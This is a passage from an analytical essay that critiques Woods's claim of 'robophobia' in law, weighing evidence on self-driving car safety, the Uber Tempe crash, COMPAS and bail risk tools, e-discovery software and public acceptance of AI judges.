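Of the studies covered here, these experiments also come closest to testing Woods's claim that patients tolerate fewer mistakes from robot doctors, for which he cites only studies of preference. Tobia and colleagues described a treatment that went wrong, and they note that the two doctors with the highest ratings had followed bad advice from the AI. But participants were forgiving a human for trusting the machine, and nobody asked them what they thought of the machine itself.

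### How much safer a car must be

Woods writes that one study "suggests" self-driving cars will have to be 90 percent safer than human drivers before people accept them, which would mean one crash for every ten that humans have now. His source is a 2017 white paper on speeding up the testing of automated vehicles, by Ding Zhao and Huei Peng of Mcity, a vehicle research center at the University of Michigan. A paper on that subject might reasonably set a target for engineers, but such a target isn't a measurement of what the public will accept. Woods adds that others put the number much higher, but he cites no one.

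Woods's survey evidence is weaker than it sounds. He cites an American Automobile Association survey in which 90 percent of American drivers "do not feel safer" sharing the road with autonomous vehicles, but that figure includes everyone who expects no difference. In a later survey by the association, cited by Rachlinski and Wistrich, 46 percent said they would feel less safe.

In 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked how safe self-driving cars need to be. They traced part of the demand for very safe cars to drivers' belief that they are safer than average. This matters a good deal in judging whether the demand is a bias against machines. Suppose a driver has half as many crashes as the average person. A car that is 25 percent safer than average would make the roads safer if it replaced typical drivers, but she would be less safe in it than driving herself. To be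 at least as safe as she is now, she needs a car that is at least 50 percent safer than average.

Most people can't drive that well, and many who think they do are misjudging their own driving. Woods lists overconfidence among the causes of robophobia, and a driver who overrates herself would presumably turn down a human chauffeur for the same reason.

### Reasons to blame a manufacturer more

A jury might blame the maker of a driverless car more than it would blame a human driver for the same crash. This would not necessarily show bias, because manufacturers and drivers differ in ways that matter to the law.

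One difference is that a passenger in a fully driverless car has no control over it, so the company that designed the car is the obvious candidate for the blame a driver would have borne. The company can also do more than a driver to prevent future crashes. A driver dazzled for a second has little time to react, while engineers can test sensors against glare for months and then correct a fault in every car at once. If accident law is meant to reduce accidents, there is a good case for putting more of their cost on whoever can prevent them most cheaply.

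Foreseeability can shift blame toward either the human or the machine. In the one accident for which Zhang's participants blamed the human more, the driver had a chance to anticipate the danger. The participants may have assumed that a person would be better at that than a machine. People who judge this way are responding to what each driver could have foreseen, as negligence law requires.

A defendant's resources also matter, because a company can usually pay a large award and spread the cost over its customers. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research in which mock jurors treated companies more severely than individuals for the same conduct. An experiment that compares a human driver with a carmaker may therefore reflect feelings about corporations. Rachlinski and Wistrich's own experiments largely avoid this problem, since the same taxi company owned both kinds of cab.

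The other reasons could still explain their first result. Judges may have thought that a company should have tested its sensors for glare, or expected more of a machine despite reading that the accident rates were similar. Woods accepts that punishing a machine more harshly "makes sense" if one expected it to be perfect.

The second result is much harder to defend in this way, because the company had already accepted liability and the man's injuries were identical. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined a faster impact, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, but that would be a misreading of the case. They also suggest that some judges may have added punishment to an award that was only supposed to compensate, which would be a legal error. The damages experiment is therefore the better evidence that judges are biased against machines, although its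 median award did not change.

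## Whether the experiments explain what law does

A legal rule shows bias in Woods's sense only if the machine does the job at least as well as the human and nothing else explains the rule better. Most of his main legal examples fail one of these conditions. Courts, voters and governors can reject a machine for reasons unrelated to fear of it.

### Risk scores in Wisconsin and California

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentencing judge's use of a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him and allowed judges to keep consulting such scores, but held, as Woods reports, that a score must not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Woods treats the ruling as a sign of deep skepticism about algorithms, even though it left the tool in use.

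It is also unclear whether COMPAS was better than a judge at sentencing. Woods's evidence that algorithms match or beat judges comes mainly from bail, where the judge largely has to predict whether someone will miss court or commit a crime. A sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame, and a forecast of reoffending measures neither. The court expressed this kind of worry when it said that heavy reliance on COMPAS would raise the question of whether a defendant had received an individualized sentence.

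Secrecy may also explain the court's limits on COMPAS, because the company that sold the tool would not reveal how it weighed the facts about a defendant. Woods agrees that a private tool nobody can review is worrying, but says its "nonhuman nature" is not the reason. He is right, but this weakens his example, because a court that objects to secrecy is not objecting to machines. A fair test is whether the court would have let a judge treat a probation officer's prediction as decisive. Presumably it would not, because the judge is supposed to decide the sentence herself.

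California's Proposition 25 would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, and about 56 percent of voters rejected it in November 2020. Bail bond companies, whose whole business in the state was at stake, campaigned against the measure. Some civil rights groups also opposed it, partly because they expected the assessments to reproduce racial bias. Woods mentions the industry's opposition but doesn't ask how much of the result it explains.

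Woods does have some evidence here. One opponent warned of "computer programs" making important justice decisions and compared them to the algorithms behind online advertising. Campaigners with money at stake presumably choose arguments they expect to work, so they must have thought many voters disliked the idea. But we can't tell from the vote totals how many people voted against algorithms, how many voted for cash bail and how many distrusted a complicated measure.

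Proposition 25 also does badly on the first condition. The best evidence that an algorithm could outperform judges at bail decisions comes from a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Woods cites. They trained an algorithm on New York City cases, simulated its decisions, and estimated that it could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. California would instead have given judges scores from other tools, and the judges could have departed from those scores. A voter could therefore accept all of the study's findings and still doubt that Proposition 25 would work.

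### Lawyers and document review

Before a civil trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, and software can often find them faster and more thoroughly than lawyers can. Yet in a survey Woods cites, only 31.1 percent of practicing attorneys used such software in all or most of their cases. He considers several explanations for this reluctance and finds none convincing.

The first condition is easier to meet here than in the other examples, at least for large collections of documents, where Woods says the machine's advantage is greatest. But a lawyer with a few hundred emails to read may save nothing by setting up the software. The survey figure doesn't account for the size of the cases, and it leaves out lawyers who use the software only when a case is big enough to justify it. Firms that bill by the hour also have less reason to finish the work quickly.

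Woods notes that lawyers regularly use computers for keyword searches and tend to be overconfident in the results. This looks more like attachment to a familiar method than a general fear of machines.

Woods quotes a 2015 decision calling it "black letter law" that courts will permit software-assisted review. The remaining complaint, from Judge Andrew Peck, is that opposing lawyers demand so much involvement and verification that they discourage people from using the software. If those lawyers would accept a human review with fewer questions, they are applying the kind of double standard Woods describes. But a litigant gains from making the other side's work more expensive, whatever she thinks of algorithms.

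### Uber's tests in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days later. Woods contrasts this with the lack of any special response to the 1,010 people killed on Arizona's roads that year in crashes with human drivers. He doesn't give the miles driven by either, so the comparison doesn't show whether self-driving cars or human drivers were safer.

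The Arizona Department of Transportation's *2018 Motor Vehicle Crash Facts for the State of Arizona* (2019) supplies one half of the calculation. Vehicles in the state covered about 66.1 billion miles:

1,010 deaths ÷ 66,145 million miles × 100 million = 1.53 deaths per 100 million miles

That is one death for roughly every 65 million miles. Uber's cars had driven far fewer miles than that. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the fleet passed its first million in September 2017, after about a year. Its total six months later was higher, but 5 million is a generous upper limit. The cars would have had to average about 150,000 miles a week over those six months to reach it, and Fortune (2017) reported that they were driving just over 20,000 a week in March 2017.

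The table gives Uber's death rate for three possible total distances. The interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a single death. The last column gives the chance that a fleet as safe as Arizona's drivers would have had at least one death over that distance.

| Uber's total miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% interval | Chance of a death at Arizona's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
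| 1 million | 100 | 2.5 to 557 | 1.5% |
| 3 million | 33 | 0.8 to 186 | 4.5% |
| 5 million | 20 | 0.5 to 111 | 7% |

Even with 5 million miles, Uber's rate per mile was about 13 times Arizona's. Woods chose this comparison to show that people overreact to machines, but once we count miles, it is evidence against that claim.

The evidence is not very firm. If the fleet had driven 5 million miles, its true death rate could have been anything from a third of Arizona's rate to more than 70 times that rate. People also started counting Uber's miles because someone had died, and with several companies testing cars, an early death at any one of them was more likely than one at Uber in particular. In a comment republished in Stanford CIS's *Uber’s transparency is key to making self-driving cars safer*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the crash was "not statistically determinative" but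 "uncomfortably soon". Showing that a fleet is as safe as human drivers would have taken far longer. Government Technology reports a RAND estimate that it takes 275 million miles without a death.

The governor had other evidence besides the death. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018), published two days before the governor's order, reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' for more than a year while the company reduced some safety precautions. *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* (Gonzalez) described internal documents showing that the cars struggled to go 13 miles without a driver stepping in. Uber had already halted its tests nationwide (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). The governor's order applied to Uber, not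 to self-driving cars in general. Its competitor Waymo kept testing in Arizona and opened a paid service near Phoenix that December.

### What the accident investigators found

Woods says that police thought no driver, human or machine, could have avoided the crash. His source is a newspaper story published three days after it. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The woman at the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

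The software also performed badly. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

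Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's standard braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In this case, an ordinary car with standard safety equipment might well have done better than the self-driving one.

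Woods offers Arizona as an example of a state being too hard on self-driving cars, but the NTSB faulted it for being too lax. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors. It also criticized the state for having no process, before the crash or since, for approving tests on safety grounds.

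The suspension fails the first condition, because nothing known in March 2018 showed that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. In Uber's defense, another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents its test cars had been in while driving themselves. The suspension probably fails the second condition too, because one would expect a cautious official to stop a test of any dangerous product that had just killed someone, if the company running the test had a poor record.

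### Tesla and the driverless taxis

Woods's Tesla figures do count miles, but they compare unlike things, as he partly concedes. The Tesla report he cites contains part of a fairer comparison. Teslas driven without the semi-autonomous technology had one accident or crash-like event for every 1.92 million miles, already about four times better than the national average. With the technology on, that figure improved by a factor of about 1.7, not seven. Even this probably overstates the benefit, since drivers tend to use the technology on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer. Tesla's count, which includes "crash-like events", may also not measure the same thing as the government's crash statistics.

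In an analysis from around the time of the Uber crash, Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, calculated that prototype autonomous cars had 4.3 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 for human drivers (Streetsblog LA, 2019). Miller was not a neutral observer of Uber, since according to Fortune (2018) he had warned its managers days before Herzberg's death that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage."

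Data from driverless taxis now provide much better evidence than Woods had. Waymo (2023) compared its first 7.1 million miles with human driving in the areas where it operates and found 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.85 for humans. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo extended the comparison to 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

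These are a company's studies of its own cars, but they compare the cars with human benchmarks for the same cities and cover enough miles to give useful evidence about injuries, though not about deaths. At Arizona's 2018 rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.9 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence about fatal crashes.

Waymo's cars in those cities now seem to meet the first of the two conditions. A city that banned them today would be a far better example for Woods than Arizona in 2018, though he would still have to rule out other motives, such as protecting taxi drivers' jobs. Uber's record shows that the evidence doesn't apply to every company that builds self-driving cars.

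### Judges who depart from risk scores

Court records, unlike questionnaires or lists of controversial laws, show what officials do in real cases, but they don't show why. A judge who overrules a risk score may distrust machines. She may also have information the score doesn't reflect, for example that the defendant's brother has offered to drive him to court. Or she may have an aim other than preventing missed court dates, because a high risk of missing one does not settle whether it is right to jail someone for shoplifting.

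Woods relies on Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) for the finding that most Kentucky judges ignored or overruled the algorithm's guidance. Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law changed how judges set bail, but it only slightly increased the number of people released, and over time judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

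This is strong evidence that giving judges an algorithm doesn't guarantee the benefits predicted in simulations, but weak evidence of robophobia. The judges' gradual return to old habits is equally consistent with losing faith in the tool after seeing it err, as participants did in Dietvorst's experiments, and with deciding that its recommendations did not suit their county. Stevenson's data show the change in behavior and its results, but cannot separate these motives.

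Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac got closer in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Risk tools tend to give young defendants high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges systematically treated them leniently. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less culpable. A judge who spares a 19-year-old despite a high score may fully agree with the forecast. Her decision looks like a mistake if it is measured only by reoffending, but she is also weighing culpability, which the tool does not measure. This does not explain every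 departure from the tools, but it shows that counting departures will exaggerate any bias against algorithms.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges make bail decisions more accurate when they override an algorithm. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so they developed statistical methods to get around this missing information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), they found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to highly salient events.

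This is the best evidence from real courts that judges are often wrong to depart from the algorithm, at least if bail is meant to prevent misconduct before trial. It largely rules out the defense that judges in general have useful information that the algorithm lacks. But it doesn't show that judges dislike machines. A judge who overrates her own insight would overrule a human adviser just as readily, like the forecasters in Logg's experiments who gave little weight to advice from anyone.

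None of the three studies compares judges who receive a recommendation from an algorithm with judges who receive the same one from a person, a comparison that would settle this question. Rachlinski and Wistrich made such a comparison for judges' reactions to a crash, but not for their use of advice.

### Would people accept a robot judge?

Bias could also enter the law through the public's expectations. Woods quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who predicts that having a human make major legal decisions may become a basic sign of fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge.

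The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. It also seemed to come more from beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that litigants need a human to listen to them. If so, much of the objection is a belief about performance, which could be right or wrong and might change with better evidence.

These results support Woods's claim that people prefer human judges, but they complicate his view of what the law should do about that preference. People are more likely to obey courts they consider fair. A legislature might therefore keep human judges because it wants the public to accept their rulings, even if every legislator believes the machine is more accurate. The public's bias would then help explain the law even if lawmakers weren't biased. Woods might reply that lawmakers should try to change public opinion instead,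 and the effect of hearings and clearer decisions suggests that they could.

### Causes and justifications

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give a longer list of reasons why people reject algorithms, including a wish to make their own choices, moral or emotional qualms, faith in an expert's special knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms work and a greater readiness to forgive human errors. They think some aversion rests on bias or missing information and can do serious harm. But they call aversion "rational and even appropriate" in some circumstances, as when a person has local knowledge that the algorithm lacks or reasonably cares about something besides accuracy.

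Sunstein and Gaffe give an example in which an outsider could easily mistake a difference in aims for aversion. Ride-sharing drivers often ignored an algorithm that told them where to look for passengers, particularly when its advice conflicted with their own experience. But its designers wanted to make the best use of all drivers together, not to maximize each driver's income, so some drivers may have been better off ignoring it. Sunstein and Gaffe still suspect that aversion played a part, and they may be right, but the drivers' choices alone aren't enough to establish it.

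Like the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, they point to evidence that aversion is weaker in real decisions than in hypothetical ones, but they leave open whether this is true in every kind of situation.

Not every good reason on their list applies to public decisions. Someone who plans her own vacation without an algorithm is entitled to enjoy the planning, even if the vacation turns out worse, but a judge deciding whether someone else goes to jail has no similar claim. Woods makes much the same distinction between personal choices and choices that harm other people, and it is one of the strongest parts of his argument.

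Woods's general reply to lists of reasons why people reject machines is that an explanation is not a justification. In his view, knowing the reasons does not make "the costs of our misjudgment any more acceptable." That is a good answer to someone who defends a worse bail decision by saying that algorithms make her uneasy. It does not answer the Virginia judge who spares a young defendant out of mercy, or the governor who stops a company's tests because its cars seem unsafe, since Woods has not shown that either of them misjudged anything.
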